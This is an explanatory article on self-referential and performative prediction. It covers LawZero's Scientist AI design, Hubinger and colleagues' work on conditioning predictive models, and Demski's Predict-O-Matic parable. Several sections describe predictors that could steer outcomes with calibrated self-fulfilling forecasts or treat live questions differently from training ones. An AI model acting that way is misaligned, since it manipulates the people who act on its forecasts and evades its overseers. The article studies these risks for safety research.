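# Self-reference and feedback in predictive models that condition on their own outputs

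## How a predictor's output can become part of what it predicts

In machine learning, a predictor is a trained function that takes a question and its context and returns a probability. Usually the prediction does not affect the event it is about. A weather forecast, for example, does not change the weather. Self-reference occurs when a prediction instead depends on itself, through its computation, through a description of it, or through its effects.

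Economists recognized this problem long before computer scientists did. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would trigger economic activity that invalidated it. Machine learning mostly ignored the problem, because its standard theory assumes that a model's predictions don't change the process that generates the data. Two groups have since taken it up. One worries about "oracle AI", a system that would only answer questions; *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) dates that concern to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke. The other studies ordinary statistical models used by banks and digital platforms, and took its vocabulary from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). A prediction is performative if releasing it changes the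 probability of what it predicts.

A natural way to keep a prediction from depending on itself is to train the predictor on a fixed dataset, a set of records that closes before training starts and to which nobody adds anything the predictor has caused. Whether this works depends on how the dependence would arise, and explaining that requires a distinction from the theory of causation.

### Learning that something happened and making it happen

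Suppose a lender holds records of 1,000 past loans, 100 of which ended in default. For a new applicant about whom the lender knows nothing else, the records suggest a probability of 0.10. Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 borrowers had missed a rent payment before they applied, and that 40 of those 200 defaulted. If the new applicant has missed a payment too, the probability becomes 40 out of 200, or 0.20. This is conditioning: keep only the cases in which the stated fact holds, and take the share of them in which the outcome occurs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the definition reads

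$$\Pr(A \mid B) = \frac{\Pr(A \,\&\, B)}{\Pr(B)},$$

which here gives 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20.

According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023), prompting a language model works in much the same way. The prompt serves as an observation, and the model predicts what would most likely accompany it. Such inference can run backwards in time. In the paper's example, if someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday.

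Intervening on a variable means setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal process alone. The variable still has its usual effects, but its value is no longer evidence about its usual causes. The notation for setting X to x is do(X = x).

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize, so anyone who watches the expert choose box 1 can be certain that the prize is in it. Someone who chooses box 1 by tossing a coin learns nothing about the arrangement, and the chance of a prize stays at one half. The same box is opened in both cases, but P(prize | box 1) = 1 while P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2.

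Conditioning on its dataset changes a predictor's probabilities without changing the world. Releasing one of those probabilities may change the world, so *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats the release as an intervention. The paper also distinguishes Q, the value the trained predictor computes, from Q̃, the deployed prediction, which is the value actually released. The two can differ, and sometimes no value is released.

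### Three routes from an output back to itself

The simplest form of self-reference would be a computation that needs its own result before it can start, like a spreadsheet cell whose formula refers to that same cell. This can't happen when a trained network answers a question, because the question and the network's weights (the numbers set by training) are fixed before the computation starts. The network computes its layers in order and produces the answer at the end, so no step can use an answer that does not exist yet. This depends only on the order of the computation, so it holds whatever the network has learned. Bengio and colleagues also make their predictor stateless, which means that its output depends on the current question and not on any stored record of earlier ones.

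A computation cannot read its own result in advance, but it can test candidate results. Similarly, someone can solve an equation with the unknown on both sides without knowing the solution beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model might search in this way for a prediction that would come true if the model made it.

Outputs that already exist are a separate case. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it predicts each new token from all the earlier ones, including those it wrote. This isn't circular, because the earlier tokens are already fixed when the model reads them. But the model can still draw false conclusions if it treats its own output as evidence from outside, as Ortega and colleagues show.

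A question can also describe an output without containing it. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026), which evaluates introspection in language models, includes a prompt in which the model is given an ethical dilemma, told that it is about to work through it step by step, and asked for the probabilities that its "future self" will give at the end. The whole prompt is fixed before the model starts, but the correct answer depends on what the model will do.

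In a tighter version, a predictor is asked for the probability that the number it is about to return will be above 0.5. Answers of 1 and 0 are both correct. If "above" is changed to "below", no answer is correct, because any number under 0.5 makes the statement true, so the answer should have been 1, and any other number makes it false, so the answer should have been 0. In both cases the input is fixed and the computation runs normally, but the input does not determine a single correct answer.

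Bengio and colleagues build such descriptions in levels so that no statement can refer to its own prediction. They start with ordinary statements about the world, then add statements about the deployed predictions for questions that use those statements, then statements about the predictions for questions that use the enlarged set, and so on. Any prediction that a statement refers to in this notation is therefore for a question built at an earlier level. Plain English has no such levels, so the phrase "the number that the lender publishes next Tuesday" can identify a prediction by where it will appear, even if the predictor is the source of that number.

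A question can depend on a predictor's output without mentioning any predictor. Next year's share prices, for example, depend partly on what investors read, and some investors will read the output of predictive models. Those models may in turn account for other models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the regress that follows when each party's prediction has to take account of the other's prediction of it. The paper adds that two systems may behave alike because they share an origin, as instances of the same base model do. If a rival lender runs a copy of the first lender's predictor, a question about the rival's next announcement is very nearly a question about the predictor's own output.

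Researchers dispute whether present models connect such descriptions to themselves, which is an empirical question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical scenarios did so better than other models trained to predict them, and the experimenters inferred that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Critics replied that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage beyond this. Another test asked models which of two equally applicable rules they would follow, and every model scored only marginally above chance. These results give only weak support for rich self-knowledge in the models tested, but a model could still predict its own output correctly through resemblance alone.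 A fixed input does not settle the question, so one has to argue about what training is likely to produce.

In the remaining case, people respond to a released prediction, and their response changes the correct answer. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast that a certain road will be the fastest, which can prove wrong if enough drivers follow it and jam the road. A recommendation can instead help make its own prediction come true. If a platform displays a video prominently because it predicts that a visitor will like it, the visitor is more likely to click. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) writes the correct answer in such cases as P(Y | do(F)), the probability of the outcome Y once someone has released forecast F.

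A fixed input does not prevent this feedback, because the output changes the outcome after the computation has finished. A fixed dataset does not change how drivers behave, but it might keep their behaviour from shaping the predictor, so that training does not favour a number because of the effects its release would have. That claim depends on how training works and what a model generalises from it, and it needs a separate defence.

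### A loan whose forecast changes the risk

Perdomo and colleagues introduce the subject with a bank. The bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default, charges a high interest rate on that account, and so makes default more likely still. A version with numbers shows the loop exactly. Let a lender publish a default probability p for a borrower, and let the borrower then default with probability

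$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p.$$

The response function f gives the true probability of the outcome once prediction p is published. If the lender publishes nothing, the borrower defaults with probability 0.1. Every ten percentage points of published risk add six points of real risk, because they make the loan more expensive.

The figures are invented, and a real lender would seldom know the function. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the decision-maker does not know how the data will respond to a model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) also uses f(p) for the response, but assumes that the forecaster knows f and the person asking for the forecast does not.

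Suppose the lender's records come from years in which it published nothing, and one borrower in ten defaulted. A predictor that fits these records well returns 0.10. As long as the number stays in a drawer, it is correct. It is then what the economists Grunberg and Modigliani called a private prediction in 1954, one without causal power, as opposed to a public prediction that can alter events. Now the lender publishes it, and

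$$f(0.10) = 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.16.$$

Of 1,000 such borrowers, 160 will default, although the forecast implied 100. The predictor correctly summarised accurate records, but those records describe borrowers for whom no one had announced a forecast.

The right report depends on the predictor's aim. If the aim is to say how the borrower would fare with nothing published, the report should be 0.10, and its inaccuracy after publication doesn't count against it. If the aim is a forecast that remains correct once it is public, the report should be 0.25, since f(0.25) = 0.25. A lender who keeps retraining on fresh data also ends up at 0.25. If the aim is the best expected score under the usual squared-error penalty, the report should be 0, because a lower number makes default rarer and the outcome easier to forecast. This last report is odd because a forecaster who knows f knows that a borrower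 whose published risk is 0 still defaults one time in ten.

Each of these aims is defensible, so calling a predictor "wrong" about the loan means little without saying which aim it was supposed to serve. A separate question is which number a given training method would produce, and researchers have taken four main positions on it.

Bengio and colleagues would keep the training data fixed, so that training never favours a predictor for the effects its deployment would have. Explicit code around the predictor (the scaffold) would decide which number, if any, to release. Hubinger and colleagues think a capable model may reason about its own output anyway, because historical data give it no incentive either to account for its influence or to ignore it. Perdomo and colleagues seek predictions that hold up after deployment, using models that best fit the data their own release produces. Oesterheld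 and colleagues focus on scoring, because a proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy when the forecast cannot affect the outcome, but generally loses that property when it can.

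## The case that a fixed dataset keeps a predictor from referring to itself

A lender's prediction can affect a borrower only after the lender publishes it. If the training data were collected before then, they contain no effects of that prediction, so training can't have favoured it for its effects. Bengio and colleagues base their case on this observation. The predictor at the centre of their design, the Scientist AI, takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x.

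The design comes from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) listed two ways to keep such a predictor from becoming an agent: training it on an objective that does not depend on interaction with the world, or asking it only counterfactual questions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) combined both in a non-technical proposal. LawZero announced the formal version that July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

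The case has two parts. First, the number that training aims at depends only on prior beliefs and old records, so its definition isn't circular. Second, training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions. The second part matters because a real training run stops short of its target, and the resulting predictor may lack the target's good properties.

Each record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation, such as "borrower 417 missed the March payment", is a measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Every other record is a communication act, such as "a credit bureau wrote in 2024 that borrower 417 was a poor risk". That record is true if the bureau wrote the sentence, whether or not the bureau was right. Old forecasts therefore enter the data as statements somebody made, and the predictor has to explain them but is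 not rewarded for imitating them. For similar reasons, the design starts from random weights rather than an existing language model.

### Statements about predictions, built in levels

A predictor that can be asked about the effects of its releases needs variables that stand for those releases, and the levels described earlier supply them. Let S₀ hold the ordinary statements about the world, and let L_k hold the combinations that "and" and "not" can make from the statements available at level k. The next level is then

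$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \{\text{“}\tilde{Q}_n(y \mid x).b\text{”} : x, y \in L_k\}.$$

The new statement means that the b-th binary digit of the deployed prediction for y given x is 1, where n is the number of records used to build the predictor. It concerns a single digit because every statement must be true or false. In binary, 0.25 is 0.01, so if the lender publishes 0.25 for "borrower 417 defaults", the statement about the first digit after the point is false and the statement about the second is true. A further digit shows whether the lender released anything.

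The earlier paradox came from a question that no answer fits, "the number returned for this question will be below 0.5". A number is below 0.5 when its first binary digit is 0, so y would have to be the statement "not Q̃(y | x).1". But a statement about Q̃(y | x) can be formed only after y exists, and that statement belongs to a higher level than y. The language therefore contains no such y, and the paradox can't arise in it.

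The levels restrict only what a question can refer to. "Borrower 417 defaults" belongs to S₀, even though the number the lender publishes about it may help cause the default. S₀ is also written in plain language, so whoever admits statements to it has to keep out phrases like "the number the lender publishes next Tuesday".

### Why the records cannot depend on the release

Bengio and colleagues represent causes with standard causal models, in which a mechanism computes each variable's value from a finite set of parents and some independent noise. They allow only models in which Q̃_n is not an ancestor (a parent, a parent's parent, and so on) of any of the first n records.

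This restriction is minor because it follows from chronology. The lender closed its files before it trained the predictor, so this year's published numbers can't have caused last year's defaults. The subscript n matters, however, because the rule still allows an earlier predictor, trained on fewer records, to have influenced later records, and it may well have done so. That influence raises the problem of retraining.

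The rule divides the variables into two groups, past and future. The past contains the records, the choice of which facts to record, the candidate causal models, and every variable that could have helped cause a record. All other variables are in the future, including every prediction that the current predictor might release. A variable's date matters only because it affects whether the variable could have influenced the records.

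To justify applying a predictor trained on past variables to future ones, the design requires every future variable to share its mechanism with some past variable. For example, if losing a job led past borrowers to miss payments, it must affect the next borrower in the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the assumption that causal laws don't change with time. This assumption is much easier to accept for job losses than for the effects of published predictions, which the old records may not contain.

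### A target with only one value

The predictor's target is the posterior, the probability that results from taking prior beliefs P₀ and conditioning them on the dataset D_n:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n) = \frac{P_0(y, x, D_n)}{P_0(x, D_n)}.$$

Suppose the lender is unsure only about the default rate, starts by giving every rate from 0 to 1 equal weight, and has records of 100 defaults among 1,000 loans. The posterior probability that the next borrower defaults is (100 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or about 0.101, if nothing is published. Anyone who knows the prior and the records can calculate this probability without knowing what the lender will do with it.

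The right-hand side of the formula contains the prior, the records and the question, but not Q, so the division has exactly one result as long as the denominator is above zero. Defining the posterior therefore doesn't require solving p = f(p), the equation a self-consistent prediction has to satisfy, which can have one solution, several or none.

The borrower still responds to what the lender publishes, so the design includes the published number in the question. For each number q, the predictor has to give the probability of default if the lender publishes q. If the posterior has captured the loan's response function, the correct answers are 0.10 for q = 0, 0.16 for q = 0.10, 0.25 for q = 0.25 and 0.40 for q = 0.50. Each question has a single answer, determined separately from the others. The answer for q = 0.25 equals q, but training does not look for such a match. The scaffold can look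 for it later, when it chooses what to release.

A question that doesn't specify what, if anything, the lender publishes also has a single answer, but that answer depends on the prior over what is published. Assume that the published number gives no other information about the borrower. If the prior assigns probability 1 to the lender publishing nothing, the posterior probability of default is 0.10. If the prior is uniform over published numbers from 0 to 1, the answer is the average of f, which is 0.40. If the prior assigns probability 1 to the lender publishing 0.25, the answer is 0.25. The target therefore still depends on beliefs about the predictor's own output, but those beliefs enter through the prior, before training, so nobody has to solve an equation to find them.

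Bengio and colleagues also require a training objective J that equals zero at P_n and is positive everywhere else. This is useful when several forecasts would each come true if released. All of them would satisfy an objective that required only self-consistency, so something other than the data would have to determine which one the predictor gave, and a preference about outcomes could influence that selection.

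### Releases enter as interventions

One half of Requirement 3.28 in the paper concerns how the predictor should interpret a release. The predictor must learn to answer questions of the form Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)), in which someone sets the deployed prediction from outside. This intervention may change the predictor's probabilities for future variables but must not change its probabilities for past ones.

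The loan example shows what goes wrong when a predictor treats a published number as evidence. In the earlier example, borrowers who had missed a rent payment defaulted 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for borrowers in general. Suppose that the lender publishes 0.20 only for applicants who have missed a payment, and that publication adds 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 to anyone's risk. A predictor that has no access to the applicant's rent history and treats the published 0.20 as evidence will infer a missed payment and return 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32. If it treats the number as an intervention, it infers nothing about rent and returns 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. For an applicant about whom nothing else is known, publishing 0.20 would result in a risk of 0.22, so 0.32 is too high.

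Fornasiere and colleagues state the same idea in ordinary language. They would ask, in effect, "you may well answer differently, but how likely would Y be if your answer were q?", and repeat the question for many values of q. They took this approach from Armstrong and O'Rorke's work on oracles, and they call evaluating these counterfactuals accurately an open problem. The July paper also has a formal gap here, because the language that Bengio and colleagues build level by level does not yet include expressions with do(). They leave that extension to later work.

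The other half of Requirement 3.28 applies when training simulates a release and follows its effects. No signal may then flow back through the deployed prediction into the predictor. Suppose a training step simulates publishing the predictor's current number p for the loan, then scores p by squared error against the simulated borrowers. The expected penalty is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))p^2 = 0.1 + 0.4p - 0.2p^2.$$

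Its slope is 0.4 − 0.4p, which is positive for every p below 1, so ordinary training would lower the report to 0, where the expected score is best. A stop-gradient treats f(p) as a constant, which changes the slope to 2(p − f(p)) = 0.8p − 0.2, so training settles at 0.25.

The block removes the reward for changing what borrowers do but leaves the loop in place, since the number still settles at a value consistent with its own effect. Fornasiere and colleagues avoid the loop in training by supplying q from outside in every such question.

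### No reward for consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose, then throw the game to make his prediction accurate. Requirement 3.36 is meant to ensure that training never gives a predictor a reason to make its own predictions come true. It forbids the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing among saved versions from favouring a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This covers consequences that occurred and those that someone predicts or wants.

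The rule about saved versions excludes the common engineering practice of testing several versions in live use and keeping the most accurate. Suppose a lender trains three versions of its predictor and tries each at a different branch. One publishes 0 for every borrower, another 0.10 and another 0.25. By the formula above, their average squared errors will be 0.100, 0.138 and 0.1875. If the lender keeps the version with the smallest error, it keeps the one that publishes 0. That choice rewards a prediction for its influence on outcomes, even though no gradient was computed from live outcomes. A developer who follows Requirement 3.36 has to choose using the old records alone, and gives up the evidence from live trials that developers most like to have.

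A predictor may still predict the consequences of its predictions. Scoring may penalize it for misjudging the probability that a published 0.50 would lead to default, but must not reward it because the borrower repaid. The scaffold may use such probabilities openly. Its guardrail compares the estimated risk of harm if a prediction is published with the risk if nothing is, and withholds the prediction when the difference is too large.

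Even without an explicit reward, questions about the future might distort a model's account of the past. Predictions about past and future borrowers share mechanisms, so when an estimate of next year's defaults fits badly with the explanation of last year's, training could reduce the mismatch by revising either one. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the objective so that the correction can go in only one direction:

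$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D_n) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}}; \mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})).$$

Q_past holds the predictor's beliefs about the records and what explains them, and Q_future holds its predictions about later events, including the effects of releases. The predictor uses its explanation of old defaults to forecast new ones, but the stop-gradient operator sg prevents a loss on the forecast from altering the explanation. Bengio and colleagues offer this as one way to meet Requirement 3.36. They have not yet analysed whether it also meets the stronger, mathematical condition they call consequence-invariance.

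### Consequence-invariance and a random walk

Fornasiere and colleagues count a system as goal-directed when it breaks a symmetry, preferring one outcome to another with all else equal. The July paper makes that idea exact. It considers every way of relabelling possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. Swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year is a simple case. If σ is such a relabelling, a predictor is consequence-invariant when

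$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every σ and every question that the language can express both ways. The posterior P_n has this property, and the proof is short: σ leaves D_n alone because the records lie in the past, and it leaves P₀ alone by definition, so it can't change a ratio of P₀-probabilities that involve D_n.

Example 5.6 in the paper applies the definition to a point that moves along the whole numbers, one step at a time. The deployed prediction q is the stated probability that the next step goes right. The actual probability is also q, except that it is 1/4 when q is below 1/4 and 3/4 when q is above 3/4. (The inequality printed in the paper would give a right step the probability 1 − q, but the surrounding argument requires the version given here.) Every prediction between 1/4 and 3/4 therefore matches the actual probability, so accuracy can't be used to choose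 among them.

A predictor could use that freedom to steer the point, for example to +10, by returning 0.75 whenever the point is to the left of +10 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right. The point would then drift toward +10 by half a step per move and take 20 moves on average to get there from 0. The forecasts would be well calibrated, since steps with a forecast of 0.75 would go right three-quarters of the time. Training on live scores would even reinforce the steering, because a forecast of 0.75 has a lower expected squared error than one of 0.50 (0.1875 against 0.25).

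Relabeling the worlds by swapping left and right preserves the prior that Bengio and colleagues assume, because every deployed prediction is equally likely under it. An invariant predictor must therefore return probabilities at z and −z that add up to 1, so at 0 it must return exactly 0.50. The table gives the probability of a right step under three ways of steering.

| Position | Steer to +10 | Steer to 0 | Steer to the nearer of −10 and +10 |
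|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Steering to +10 fails the condition because the entries at −5 and 5 add up to 1.50. Steering to 0 passes, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition gives no protection against steering to a target that the symmetry leaves unchanged. The last column also passes, because swapping −10 and +10 leaves the pair the same. If both of those points were harmful, an invariant predictor could still drive the system into harm, as long as it did not favour one over the other. The condition rules out favouring one outcome over another that is equivalent under the prior, but it does not rule out all steering.

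More symmetries exclude more targets. In a companion example, the point moves around a circle, and a random shift after deployment makes every starting position equally likely. A rotation can then take any position to any other, so an invariant predictor can't single one out. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many such symmetries the real world has for a given harm, or how many of them a limited language can express, though they call this critical.

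The choice of prior matters just as much. If the prior makes every deployed prediction equally likely, the posterior probability of a right step is 0.50 at every position, and the predictor doesn't steer the system either way. If the prior instead assigns probability 1 to the system releasing the forecasts that steer to +10, those forecasts come true when released, so the posterior matches them. The posterior also counts as invariant, because swapping left and right no longer preserves the prior. A footnote in the paper concedes that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior. Whoever sets the prior's assumptions about future releases therefore has to avoid favouring an outcome, and whether they have done so can't be checked mathematically.

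Testing a trained system for the property would also be hard. Bengio and colleagues describe their requirement as "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior" and say that they may eventually want a weaker one. To catch a violation, a tester must first find a relabelling that preserves the prior and moves the events of interest. This is easy when two applicants have identical files, because the tester can swap them and check whether their probabilities change. The tester can't swap default and repayment in the same way, because their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. A predictor that understates both applicants' risks by the same amount also passes the swap test, and only the ordinary penalty for inaccuracy would count against it.

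### Proof, design and assumption

For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues require invariance of the training process rather than of the trained predictor. A network with random initial weights makes lopsided errors and almost certainly isn't invariant, but training must treat a predictor and its relabelled twin alike. On the random walk, with a symmetric starting distribution, training is then exactly as likely to produce a predictor that steers to +10 as one that steers to −10. Both probabilities might still be large, so showing that they are small requires a separate argument that steering predictors are rare.

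The paper's main theorem has this form. Call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit. Sort predictors into bands with roughly equal training loss. Let R_shell be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C_bad be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every step of training,

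$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody can yet compute either quantity for a real system. The proof takes a few lines once both quantities are given, but it is hard to show that they are small.

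The parts of the case that the paper labels theorems and propositions follow from stated premises, while the parts it labels claims and assumptions rest partly on informal argument.

| Standing | Parts of the case |
|---|---|
| Proved from the definitions or stated premises | The posterior has one value; the posterior is consequence-invariant; the bound holds once C_bad exists |
| Required of whoever builds the system | Records marked as observations or communication acts; releases treated as interventions; no signal from consequences; an invariant training process |
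| Assumed or argued informally | Some candidate causal model is correct; mechanisms carry over to the future; the prior and the choice of data are neutral; training gets close to the posterior; C_bad and R_shell are small |

Bengio and colleagues also do not prove how two of the requirements, "no signal from consequences" and formal invariance, are connected. They argue that an objective that rewards outcomes would violate invariance, but they leave the exact relation to future work.

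Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because causing harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes the harm only if it passes 100 dangerous replies for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. This way of counting fits self-reference poorly, because a predictor that lowers every estimate of harm whenever its answer is going to be published makes thousands of errors by following one rule, and a single rule may not be rare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem: dangerous predictors can stop being rare if the harmful errors lie in directions along which the training loss barely changes.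 They propose giving questions about harm a guaranteed share of the training, so that such a rule would raise the loss. That helps to the extent that the training questions resemble the ones on which the rule would operate.

The guarantee covers a single predictor in a single training run. The set of records D_n stays fixed during that run, so any later observations of a release's effects can enter only a larger dataset for a new run. Whether the guarantee holds when several such predictors interact is an open question.

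Bengio and colleagues report no experiments on a trained system, but they propose training many predictors from independent random starts and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it. LawZero's later explanation of the design still lists assumptions that would benefit from empirical stress-testing, and no one appears to have published results from a trained version since.

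## The case that a predictor can reason about its own output anyway

A fixed dataset determines which answers training rewarded, but not what a capable model will do with a question unlike any in the data. A question whose answer the lender is about to publish may be the first of its kind. Hubinger and colleagues base their argument on this gap. The model's predictions never influenced its historical training data, so training gave it no reason to account for their influence. Training also gave it no reason to ignore that influence, because the data contain no case in which one of its predictions should have changed an outcome and didn't. How the model treats its own influence after release therefore depends on how it generalises.

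The table lists five rules that a network might have learned from the lender's old records. All five fit those records equally well, and their predictions differ only when the lender publishes the answer.

| What the rule does when the lender will publish its answer | Answer for old loans | Answer for a new loan |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores publication | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Works out the effect of publishing 0.10, then stops | 0.10 | 0.16 |
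| Repeats that step once | 0.10 | 0.196 |
| Repeats it until the number stops changing | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Averages over all numbers the lender might publish, taken as equally likely | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Every rule except the first requires an estimate of how borrowers respond to a published number. The model might get this estimate from records of other lenders' announcements.

Hubinger and colleagues expect that a model might approximate the recursion by cutting it off at some depth or by assuming a prior over predictions. They don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but nobody knows what prior the model would use. They worry more about a model that searches for a self-consistent prediction. The loan example has only one such prediction, but a share price may have several. For example, if a trusted model predicts a fall, people sell and the price falls. People's reluctance to cause bad outcomes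 is a weak safeguard here, because each shareholder who hears the forecast does better by selling, even though they would all prefer the price to rise.

A model could have learned this kind of reasoning from its training text, which probably includes people working out what will happen after others hear their forecasts. The future it has to predict also includes people who consult predictive models.

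In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein list further aspects of a model's behavior that historical data don't determine. A model might predict the real world or an imagined one in which nobody sees its answer. It might consider each prediction separately or choose some predictions to make later ones easier. It might consider only the effects of its own answer, or also that similar models will probably give similar answers. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores all these influences. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely.

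They are more hopeful that a model will report its predictions honestly. A model that reports its estimated probabilities has less to compute than one that estimates them and then works out which report would score best. The two do equally well on historical data under a proper scoring rule, so training may favour the simpler one. An honest model could still arrive at a self-consistent prediction, but it would not favour one such prediction over another.

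Predicting as though nobody will see the answer doesn't always remove the feedback loop. Hudson and Treutlein describe two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own answer, but assumes that people will see the other's. Suppose two lenders' predictors do the same for one borrower, each assuming that the borrower responds only to the other lender's number. Their answers a and b must then satisfy a = 0.1 + 0.6b and b = 0.1 + 0.6a. The only solution is 0.25 for both, which is the self-consistent prediction even though each predictor ignores its own influence.

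### Telling old questions from live ones

Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that training data can contain something close to self-reference if a similar, earlier model influenced the data. Suppose last year's predictor published its predictions, and the lender trained this year's predictor on the resulting records. The new predictor caused none of those defaults, so the records meet the condition that Bengio and colleagues impose on them. But they also reflect the effect of publishing a very similar model's predictions. A network that treats its own release as another case of the same kind will account for its own influence in its predictions.

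Whether a model reasons about the effects of its own output can also depend on where it places itself in time. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking only about the past, because a prediction can't change what has already happened. They note that this remedy works only if the model correctly places itself after the events in question. If it places itself during them, it may choose its answer as though the answer could affect them. They raise a similar worry about a chain of queries in which each output becomes part of the next input. A model that is unsure which query it is answering might choose an early answer that makes the later ones easier to predict.

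The predictor could also be uncertain whether a question comes from training or from live use. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance that a loan is live and the lender will publish its answer. A self-consistent answer then satisfies p = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6p, which gives about 0.143. This is too high for an old loan, so training would push the answer back towards 0.10. If nothing in the input distinguishes live loans from old ones, the same correction applies to live loans, because a network without randomness gives identical inputs identical answers. If the context includes a date later than the last record, the network can learn to return 0.10 for old loans and something else for live ones. Being able to recognise a live question is therefore a greater threat here than being uncertain, because the model can then treat live questions differently without increasing its training loss.

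### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a broader version of the argument in a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). Predict-O-Matic is a general-purpose prediction machine that learns by something like gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. The argument starts from the fact that people act on the machine's answers, which therefore help cause the events it predicts.

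An engineer in the story then explains why the machine has no internal check on this. Its answer to a question isn't really separate from the observation it expects, so the probability of the observation given the prediction is just the probability of an event given itself, which is always one. The engineer's point depends on how the machine stores its beliefs. If it represents "the lender publishes 0.10" separately from "the borrower defaults", it can work out that publishing 0.10 leads to a default rate of 0.16, and the prediction fails the check.

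A mathematician in the story observes that a learning algorithm may never settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, and could cycle or wander indefinitely. Demski expanded on this in comments on a reply to his story. If a system explicitly looks for self-consistent predictions, something has to choose among them, even if only chance, and that choice gives the system a way to steer the world. A system that doesn't look for them still has to give some answer when people respond to its predictions. It may drift into a self-fulfilling pattern or keep contradicting itself, depending on the learning algorithm and the situation.

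Demski illustrates drift with a person who often asks the machine what they will do and tends to do what it predicts. The first predictions make the person slightly more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, especially the predictions that work best as suggestions, and the person becomes more regular still. Together they reach a fixed point without either searching for one. Demski adds that a machine able to predict this process could predict its end state at once, which would move part of the search from the world into the machine's own computation.

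In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, gave a numerical model of the drift. The two possible outcomes are A and B. A happens 99 per cent of the time when the learner predicts it, and B happens every time the learner predicts it. The learner wrongly assumes that its predictions don't affect the outcome, and it predicts each outcome as often as it estimates that outcome occurs. If it predicts B half the time, B occurs 50.5 per cent of the time. The learner then raises its estimate of B, which makes B slightly more common again, and eventually it predicts only B.

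Both of these loops need new data. If Kosoy's learner stops updating after its first thousand records, its predictions stop changing. In the discussion, Lukas Finnveden agreed that training does not favor models that look for self-fulfilling predictions when the pairs of situation and outcome are fixed in advance. But he said that training does select for models that find such predictions when the outcomes arrive after the model makes its prediction and the loss depends on them. A fixed dataset therefore stops the drift that Demski describes, but a model could still predict where such a drift would end.

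### A predictor with no model of itself

These comments appeared under John Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), which proposes that a predictor will not foresee its own influence unless somebody builds in that ability. Maxwell calls current learning algorithms "Cartesian dualists", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because they treat data about themselves like any other data. Such an algorithm's model of the world may include a machine on someone's desk that makes accurate predictions, but nothing in the model identifies that machine as the algorithm itself.

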